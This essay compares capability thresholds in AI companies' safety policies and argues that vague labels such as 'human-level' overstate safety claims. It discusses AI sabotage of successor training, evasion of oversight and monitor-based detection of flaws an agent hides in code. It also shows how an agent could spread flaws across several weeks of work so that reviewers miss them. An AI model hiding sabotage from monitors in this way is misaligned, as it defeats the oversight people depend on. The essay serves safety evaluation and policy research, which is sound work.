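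Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for these thresholds and leaves an agency to set them. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, while Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. European and American lawmakers also had to choose between regulating the capabilities they care about and regulating a quantity they can count.

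Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which is a different standard, because an AI might escape control without being superintelligent.

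## Matching research labels to company thresholds

Alignment researchers and the people who write company policies often use different names for the same future systems. Before a company can rely on a method for "early transformative AI" when handling a model rated "High", someone has to work out whether the two labels cover the same systems. Sam Bowman made the most explicit attempt to match such labels in *The Checklist* (2024). He paired the first transformative systems, meaning AI that could replace people in every remote job, with Anthropic's ASL-4, and substantially superhuman systems with ASL-5.

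### What is left of Bowman's pairing

Bowman described the pairing as an assumption. It works only if risk rises fairly predictably with capability, and he pointed out that this isn't guaranteed, because each ASL refers to the protection a model warrants. He expected ASL-4 to cover, roughly, near-human-level autonomy and plausibly catastrophic misuse. A model with uneven abilities might help someone build a weapon long before it could do an accountant's job, and it would then need ASL-4 protection without being transformative. Bowman's stages allowed for some overlap, since the period before transformative AI could extend into "the early stages of ASL-4".

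Anthropic now uses ASLs only for the safeguards on existing models, so one side of the pairing no longer exists. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its AI R&D threshold. The one closest to Bowman's ASL-4 is met by models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI that could do every remote job could also do AI research, so Bowman's transformative AI would meet this condition unless it was too expensive. But a system that met the condition might not be transformative AI in Bowman's sense, because it could replace Anthropic's researchers without being able to do other remote jobs, such as accounting.

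Some of the security that Bowman expected also survives. He thought ASL-4 would have to stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers. For models past the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic now recommends roughly Level 4 on RAND's scale to the whole industry, without promising to meet it alone. (The two 4s come from different scales and match only by coincidence.)

Anthropic has not replaced the ASL-5 half. Its list of thresholds ends with AI R&D, so a model that could only just replace the research staff falls under the same threshold as one that far surpasses them.

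The two labels have also diverged in practice. Anthropic declared its AI R&D threshold met in November 2026 because of the pace of research it expected. Yet Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The company therefore met its highest threshold before it had released anything that Bowman would have called transformative.

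### Six points of comparison

A fuller translation has to compare the labels on at least six points: the skills they cover, how independently the AI works, what it costs, how fast it works, what the company gives it access to, and what evidence would show that a system meets the label. In the table, "close" means that a system meeting one description on that point would nearly always meet the other. "Partial" means that the descriptions overlap, or that only one implies the other. "Undecidable" means that at least one description doesn't specify the point.

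| Research label and company threshold | Skills | Autonomy | Cost | Speed | Access | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman's transformative AI; Anthropic's replacement of all researchers | Partial | Close | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Partial |
| "Transformatively useful" AI; Anthropic's sabotage threshold | Partial | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable |
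| "Transformatively useful" AI; Google DeepMind's stealth level | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| "Exceptional AGI"; Google DeepMind's ML R&D automation level | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Partial | Partial |
| Human-level alignment researcher; OpenAI's "High" for self-improvement | Partial | Partial | Undecidable | Undecidable | Partial | Undecidable | Partial |
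| Greenblatt's TEDAI; Anthropic's replacement of all researchers | Partial | Close | Close | Undecidable | Undecidable | Partial | Partial |

These marks are judgements, and another reader might change a few. But 21 of the 36 are "undecidable", mostly because the research labels don't cover cost, speed or access. The last row is included for contrast, since Greenblatt's label for AI that dominates top human experts includes a cost limit, so a reader can compare it with Anthropic's on that point.

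### Usefulness, access and sabotage

The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called one threshold "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". By July, Anthropic had renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the same definition. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Together these must make it plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

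The first two of those conditions describe what the company does with the model, and the last describes what the model can do. If one copy of a model answers questions in a sealed laboratory while an identical copy writes the company's training code, only the second could meet the threshold. Anthropic accordingly titles the list "capability or usage threshold".

Greenblatt's "transformatively useful" describes the AI itself, and covers systems ranging from those that speed up R&D about tenfold to those slightly smarter than any person. A company that wanted a tenfold gain would have to rely on such a system and let it work on important code, so in practice the label gives some indication of the system's access. But a transformatively useful system that the company kept in reserve could fall short of the sabotage threshold.

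Heavy reliance on AI can also come well before a tenfold gain. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR estimated that the company's overall speed-up that autumn was only about twofold, though staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. A method designed for transformatively useful AI could therefore arrive too late for the models that first meet the sabotage threshold.

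The threshold also affects what evidence a safety method has to provide. Anthropic thinks the first argument that a model will not commit sabotage can be fairly simple and rely on the model's limited capabilities. Once the risk is harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of code review, monitoring, proof that the model cannot sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that it is not inclined to. Research on systems as capable as those Greenblatt describes would mostly have to support this second kind of argument.

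The stealth level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only how well a model understands its situation and evades oversight, not how useful it is. These can differ widely, as with Gemini 4 Argon. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching this level, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A model could also be very good at research and very bad at concealment, though this becomes hard to believe near the top of Greenblatt's range.

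Google and Anthropic also treat access differently. Google first decides whether a model has reached the stealth level, then considers how people use it when assessing the remaining risk. A very stealthy model that isn't used for important work could therefore reach Google's level without meeting Anthropic's threshold, which takes use into account.

### Google DeepMind's two vocabularies

Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda covers AI up to and moderately beyond "Exceptional AGI", which matches the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. The company's framework instead has a level for models that can automate the work of "any team" of its AI researchers at about the same cost. Matching the two matters in practice because the framework refers readers to the agenda for safeguards at the ML R&D levels.

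The level probably falls within the agenda's range at first. Google's researchers are presumably near the top of their profession, so AI that could do their jobs would be about "Exceptional" at AI research. It could be weaker in other fields, such as law or medicine, and still fall within the range, because the range has only an upper limit. Conversely, an Exceptional AGI could be excellent at most tasks but too poor at choosing research projects to replace the team.

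It is less certain how long the system would stay within the range. Google warns that models at the automation level could quickly lead to far more powerful ones. The safeguards might therefore suit the first model that replaces a research team but not the models it helps build a few months later.

### An alignment researcher and an engineer's assistant

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong engineer as an assistant. The "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that OpenAI announced in 2023 would have to do more than such an engineer, including choosing problems and deciding whether to trust results. If it could do the whole job, it could probably also run experiments and fix code for other teams, and OpenAI planned to run it on a vast scale, so it would very likely reach High.

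A system can meet OpenAI's High threshold without being a human-level alignment researcher. For example, an assistant can be excellent at debugging while a person decides what is worth building. Systems will likely reach High first, so by the time OpenAI has the alignment researcher it wants for making powerful AI safe, that researcher will probably already need High-standard security.

### A speed-up of 2.5 times

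The companies' own thresholds for AI R&D are also hard to translate into one another. The table compares the tests that depend on the pace of research, and the alternative test of whether AI replaces or surpasses researchers. It leaves out OpenAI's High level.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI ("Critical") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required speed | Twice the baseline | "Substantially" faster | Five times the baseline |
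| Baseline | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | "Historical rates", with no dates | The pace of 2024 |
| When it counts | When the company observes or expects it | After it has happened | After it has lasted several months |
| Alternative | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | At a separate, higher level, AI could replace any team of AI researchers at about the same cost | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" |

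Suppose that automating research with AI makes a company's progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the simplest case, progress without AI would still run at its 2024 rate, which was also the fastest on record. If that rate is 10 units a year, AI raises it to 25. Anthropic's test requires 20, so the company passes if further acceleration also seems likely. OpenAI's test requires 50, which the company does not reach. A step that took 20 weeks in 2024 would now take 8, and OpenAI's threshold is 4. The result under Google's test is unclear because "substantially" has no number attached.

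The gap between double and fivefold is larger than it may sound. In Anthropic's illustration, effective computing power grows 9 times in a normal year. If progress is s times as fast, then:

growth in one year = 9^s

Doubling gives 9² = 81, a speed-up of 2.5 gives 9^2.5 = 243, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would give 9⁵ = 59,049.

The answers also change if something besides AI has affected the pace of research since 2024. In each row below, AI still multiplies progress by 2.5. The rows differ only in how fast research would be going without AI, perhaps because the company has had less or more computing power.

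| Rate without AI today (2024 = 10) | Actual rate | Anthropic, April wording | Anthropic, July wording | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | Met | Met | Missed, at 2.5 times | Undecided |
| 5 | 12.5 | Met | Missed | Missed, at 1.25 times | Undecided |
| 20 | 50 | Met | Met | Met if it lasts, at 5 times | Almost certainly met |

Anthropic's April test has the same result in every row. A company with a 2.5-fold contribution from AI fails the July version if its progress without AI would be below 80% of the fastest past rate. OpenAI's test compares calendar time with 2024, so a company whose research had doubled in speed for other reasons could reach a fivefold speed-up with the same help from AI. If OpenAI counted only the speed-up caused by AI, the last row would change to a miss.

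Anthropic's real figures were close enough to its threshold for such details to matter. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold. By OpenAI's measure, a company progressing at 1.97 times its 2024 pace would be far below Critical.

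The three tests would also be triggered at different times, because only Anthropic's allows a company to rely on a forecast. Evidence from past progress can come late. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its stock market prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A forecast avoids this delay, but is much harder for outsiders to check than a record of past progress.

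### What the comparisons of policies find

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies found a good deal of agreement about which dangers to consider. The most common were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Six policies listed AI R&D or self-improvement by name: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. METR also stressed that each policy reflected a distinct approach. For example, xAI and Magic relied much more on benchmark scores than most others did.

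Companies defined thresholds differently even when they described similar people. In the excerpts METR collected, OpenAI called someone with a basic scientific education a "novice", while Microsoft called them a "medium-skilled actor". Google referred to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes attackers' resources rather than their knowledge. OpenAI's and Microsoft's High levels for biology were still fairly close, since both included meaningfully helping someone with a basic scientific education make a known weapon. Readers can compare these levels because both companies specified a kind of person and a task. Their AI R&D thresholds are harder to match because they refer to "progress", which has no equally familiar unit.

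The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But each company chooses its own tiers, so two companies could both comply without having any thresholds in common.

### Whether to share a scale

The best argument for a shared scale is that companies would find it harder to interpret thresholds in their own favour. Bowman proposed the "LeCun Test" for safety policies, named after an AI researcher who doubts the dangers these policies address. If another developer adopted a well-written policy and put a sceptic in charge of it, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. Google's acceleration level would probably do badly on this test, because a sceptic could sincerely decide that a speed-up of 2.5 times was not substantial.

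Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its own approach. It prefers arguments about risk to fixed tests, and admits that two developers may have very different ideas of what makes such an argument good. It would prefer that outside bodies decide.

OpenAI also wants common standards. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the company's framework and Anthropic's might eventually have to become widely mandated standards. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international technical standards with common measures of progress towards self-improvement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to adopt them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*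 quotes OpenAI's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which would help fill in the evidence column of the translation table. InfoCom noted that there was still no consensus at the time on basic standards for independent evaluation.

Companies have a financial reason to care where a common threshold falls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If only one company's threshold triggers such costs, its competitors gain an advantage. A common threshold would remove that advantage but also give every company a reason to argue for setting it high.

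Two candidate scales already exist, and both have serious gaps. Epoch AI's automation scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. Anthropic used this scale to report that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI R&D work, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The company urged other developers to publish similar figures using a public method so that people could compare them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026).

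This scale would make the autonomy column much easier to fill in. Replacing a whole research staff would mean something close to AL5 across the job, while an engineer's assistant might be at AL3 or AL4. But the scale does not measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time. The share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a company has passed any of the three tests.

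At the end of November, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of text prediction, as a partial basis for common limits. Pachocki acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do once they have time to reason. OpenAI published the trend for its own models but calculated it on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify the figures.

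A mistake in a single shared threshold would also affect every company. If all three companies had used OpenAI's fivefold test, the acceleration at Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold in November 2026. With different thresholds, at least one company's warning may come early enough.

Companies could use the same measurements even if their thresholds differ. For AI R&D, each could publish its current rate of progress on an agreed index, its rate in 2024, its fastest rate before AI contributed much, and an estimate of what its current rate would be without AI. The estimate would always be partly a guess, but with these figures anyone could apply Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests to every company. Google would have to explain which of the rates it considers historical.

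## How an undefined label widens a safety claim

Suppose researchers test a method for catching AI agents that sabotage their own work. They prompt three models to complete 200 software tasks and hide one flaw in each program. Each task would take a skilled programmer at most four hours. A weaker, trusted model marks suspicious passages, and a human programmer spends up to 20 minutes checking them. The method catches 95% of the 200 flaws. Because the models do the tasks about as well as skilled programmers, the researchers write in their abstract that the method works for "human-level" systems.

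A statement that a method works for all systems under a capability label is a coverage claim. This one already goes beyond the method's tested range, the systems and conditions on which somebody has actually tried it, and later readers can easily widen it:

1. The researchers try the method on three models and 200 short programming tasks.
2. They state the result for "human-level" systems, which is shorter and easier to remember than a description of the tests.
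3. The author of a survey takes "human-level" to mean able to do a person's whole job, and lists the method as suitable for such systems.
4. A company builds an agent that can run a software project for a month, calls it human-level, and adopts the method as a safeguard because of the survey.

None of these people has lied, but the company now relies on the method for month-long projects, though nobody has tried it on a task longer than four hours. The change in meaning is hard to notice because the wording stays the same from the abstract to the company's policy. If the survey had mentioned "programming tasks of up to four hours", the company would probably have seen the problem at once.

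In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide measurement into four levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, a test, and the resulting scores. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the idea to the test. In the example, the researchers had a broad idea of human-level ability and a set of four-hour tasks, but never wrote the definition that would connect them, so each reader supplied one. Readers can widen a result in the same way when it is reported only as a ratio, such as the share of a performance gap that a student model recovers.

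### Three readings of one sentence

"Human-level" is ambiguous as well as vague, so the sentence in the abstract could make at least three different claims.

| What "human-level" means | What the method is supposed to handle | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a skilled programmer at separate tasks of up to four hours | Flaws in short programs | The method misses far more than 5% of the flaws in new tasks of the same kind |
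| Able to do a skilled programmer's whole job | Also flaws in projects that last weeks or months | The method misses flaws that an agent builds up from several harmless-looking changes over a month |
| Able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert | Also flaws in contracts, laboratory plans and research | The method misses deliberate errors in a contract, although it still catches them in software |

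The tests support only the claim in the top row. A failure on new four-hour tasks would refute all three claims, because the wider ones also cover such tasks. But if the method failed on something longer than the tests covered, such as a month-long project, the researchers could reply that they meant only short tasks. Because the label is undefined, a critic could not show otherwise.

More tests of the same kind would not support the wider claim. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 audit of 16 benchmarks, makes a similar argument about claims that a model is aligned in use. None of the 16 tested whether a model helps users verify its output, so more benchmarks like them would add evidence without supporting a claim about how people and models work together.

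Even a generous assumption about longer projects leaves the result unclear. A month of 160 working hours contains 40 four-hour blocks. Suppose the agent hides one flaw in each block, and the method catches each with an independent chance of 95%. The chance that it catches all 40 is then:

0.95^40 = 0.13

"Works" also needs a definition. At least one flaw would get through in 87% of such months, but the method would almost certainly catch the agent at least once. That might be enough if the company then shut the agent down before any flaw did damage.

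### Naming the assumption

Researchers often have to extrapolate, because much alignment research is about systems that do not exist yet. To do this honestly, they need to state the assumption that justifies applying the result from the tested systems to the others. In the example, the researchers could write that they expect the method to work on month-long projects because reviewers can check these in four-hour pieces and because any serious flaw will be visible within one piece. The assumption may be false, but another team can test it by hiding flaws that are visible only when several pieces are read together.

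Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda widened a claim this way when it gave its reasons for setting aside goal drift. A more modest option is to limit the claim to the range tested. *RACC* (2026), a paper on testing language model safety, notes that all its models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and leaves much larger ones as an open question.

Some conferences already ask for this. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the paper checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on which authors state whether their claims reflect how far the results should generalise. The checklist allows ambitious goals as motivation, as long as it is clear that the paper has not reached them.

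### How often the words go further than the tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what their names suggest. It examines construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability a test is supposed to measure. The team used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, to 522. From these, 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

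| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions that papers gave, 47.8% were contested. Together with the papers that gave none, this left about 59% of the benchmarks without a widely agreed definition of what they measured. Alignment benchmarks often lacked one for terms such as "harmlessness".

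Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how a reasonable test can lead to an overly broad conclusion. They consider the test generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence about "logical reasoning".

The review has limits. Pairs of experts examined 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper can define its terms badly and still draw a cautious conclusion, so the percentages show how often the conditions for overclaiming exist, not how often overclaiming happens.

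*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used language models to identify and classify 18,574 papers that tested AI, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% range: 47.3% to 57.9%) stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The median paper's best model was also well behind the best one available at the time. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was much smaller in papers that gave the date of their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full did so.

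These papers can err in the opposite direction from the four-hour example. A study that finds an old, cheap model bad at diagnosis may lead readers to think that "AI" cannot diagnose patients, and a regulator who relied on it could underestimate what current systems can do. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know how many results would change with a better model.

There is also evidence from explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, that later authors widen claims, as the survey author does in the example. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 143 of 206 papers on user studies (69%) drew conclusions that went beyond the people studied. A typical case is "people prefer" instead of the accurate "participants preferred". *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined 34 literature reviews in the field.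 Of these, 28 did not restrict their conclusions to any sample or population, and only one review warned against overgeneralising.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for alignment papers. The closest study is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which judged 19 influential studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. No study got the top score for generalising. These scores assess the studies' evidence rather than their wording, and the studies may well have described their limits correctly. But anyone who cites one of these studies without its limits will be overclaiming.

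Uuk and colleagues add that strong evidence of this kind may be impossible to get responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there. Requiring direct tests for every coverage claim would therefore be unreasonable, so it is more important to state the assumption behind the extrapolation.

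### Arguing that a model cannot do something

Developers also need to connect tests to labels when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They may make this claim in a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable. The simplest type relies on inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how much such an argument has to specify. Their top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is too broad to test, so they break it down:

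1. Name an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and becomes as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. Choose tasks that can stand in for the attack, such as puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
3. Set the score that would indicate an apprentice's ability, ideally by testing people at both skill levels.
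4. Decide whether the model will work alone, with some supervision, or as an assistant to a person.
5. Run the tests, and show that they brought out the model's full ability.

The developer must also defend each substitution. Failing the puzzles matters only if a model that fails them could not help with the real attack, and the template makes this a separate claim with its own evidence. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at.

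An inability argument must also cover a period of time. *Safety Cases* (2024) says developers must show that a model will stay incapable while it is in use, even if people retrain it or find better ways to prompt it. It recommends a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by showing that the model fails easier versions of the dangerous task. It also warns that these arguments will stop working as AI improves, because a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

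Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and "top human-level stealth" to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. Barrett and colleagues found the argument unusually explicit, but thought its main claim was broader than the evidence. The tests moderately supported the conclusion that Gemini lacked that level of stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weakly supported the conclusion that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

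Several terms in the main claim were also undefined. The reviewers could not tell how much damage counted as "severe", whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. The argument also included no description of what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The accident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, though not what a saboteur could do without being caught. Barrett and colleagues held Google DeepMind's argument to the standard for deploying a model, though they were unsure whether the company had used it for that purpose or only as research.

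### When a loose label is better

A serious argument for leaving labels loose is that a company that knows the exact threshold can train a model to stay just below it, or change the product until a rule no longer applies. This is plausible because people also adjust their behavior around tax thresholds. A broad phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" leaves a regulator free to act on the actual danger.

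But a company can exploit a loose label more easily, by reinterpreting it, and outsiders then have no number to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a better remedy, a rule for papers about models above a certain amount of training compute. To stop developers from avoiding the rule with small but dangerous models, it would also cover any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, even if the test found nothing.

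Gaming is also much less of a worry in research papers than in rules. "We tested tasks of up to four hours" records what happened, and nobody escapes a duty by staying below four hours. A researcher could still choose easy tasks to make a method look good, but a precise description makes that easier to spot.

Precise thresholds also go out of date, which is one reason Anthropic gave for dropping its fixed levels. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better capability tests in early 2025, a model had already scored 87.7% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 69.7% for experts. A threshold at the experts' score would soon have been of little use to a regulator trying to distinguish between leading models. A loose term such as "expert-level" can remain in use when one test replaces another.

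That is a good reason to keep the general term in a long-lived policy and update the test separately, but it does not justify using the term in a coverage claim. A statement that a method worked on three named models in June 2026 will still be true in 2030, and readers will see from the date that it may no longer be relevant. A claim that the method "works for human-level systems" will look as current in 2030 as it did when it was written.

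Loose labels are useful in duties and warnings, where broad wording makes people more careful, but in assurances they make people more confident than the evidence allows. The strongest argument for them is that nobody can list every danger in advance. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers cannot test for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of. A rule that names five attacks will miss the sixth, while one that forbids "unacceptable cyber risk" at least covers it. A company can accept a broad duty to respond to new attacks and still limit its assurance to the attacks it has tested. The template roughly follows this approach, using tests for known attacks, and monitoring and a plan for revision in case new ones appear.

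Early research also needs rough terms. Goemans and colleagues defend a qualitative risk threshold as the most honest choice available, because a number would imply more rigour than anyone can achieve. Open Philanthropy listed a measurable threshold for "world-class human performance" as an open question. If researchers had to settle such questions first, they might never start, or might choose a definition that later proved useless.

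This justifies a loose label in a research goal, a conversation or the motivation for a paper, where nobody will use it to decide whether a system is safe. A loose label is also harmless when every reasonable reading leads to the same conclusion. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is not a human-level programmer on any of the three readings above. The label becomes a problem when the readings lead to different conclusions and somebody acts on one of them. The researchers then need only describe what they did, which they can do even if nobody can yet define "human-level".

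### The four-hour claim, rewritten

An adequate coverage claim should specify the skills, the elicitation, the date, the models tested, the assumption used to extend the claim beyond what was tested, and what would show the claim had failed. Developers often leave some of these out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would overturn its conclusions. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and the standard appeared only afterwards, so the companies were not ignoring agreed rules.

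A claim about a model's "virology skills" needs to specify which version of the test the developer used, because the version can change the conclusion. When models picked a single answer on one virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no improvement. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors list every safety claim in a paper with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. If the authors cannot show the evidence even to confidential reviewers, they would have to narrow the claim. This would add some work, but most of the information is already in the researchers' notes. For the invented method, the full claim might read:

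> In June 2026 we tested the method on Models A, B and C, working as coding agents with internet access. We prompted them to hide flaws but did not train them to do so. On 200 programming tasks that take a skilled programmer up to four hours, the method caught 95% of the flaws (95% range: 91% to 97%), with up to 20 minutes of human checking per task. We have not tested other kinds of work or longer projects, but we expect similar results on longer projects if every serious flaw is visible within a single four-hour piece. A catch rate below 90% on 200 new short tasks would count against our main result. A much lower catch rate for flaws spread over several pieces would show that our assumption about longer projects is wrong.

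The abstract needs only one sentence to say this: "The method caught 95% of hidden flaws in programming tasks of up to four hours." The company whose agent works for a month would then know what to test before relying on the method. It could have its agent spread flaws over several weeks of work, then count how many the reviewers found.
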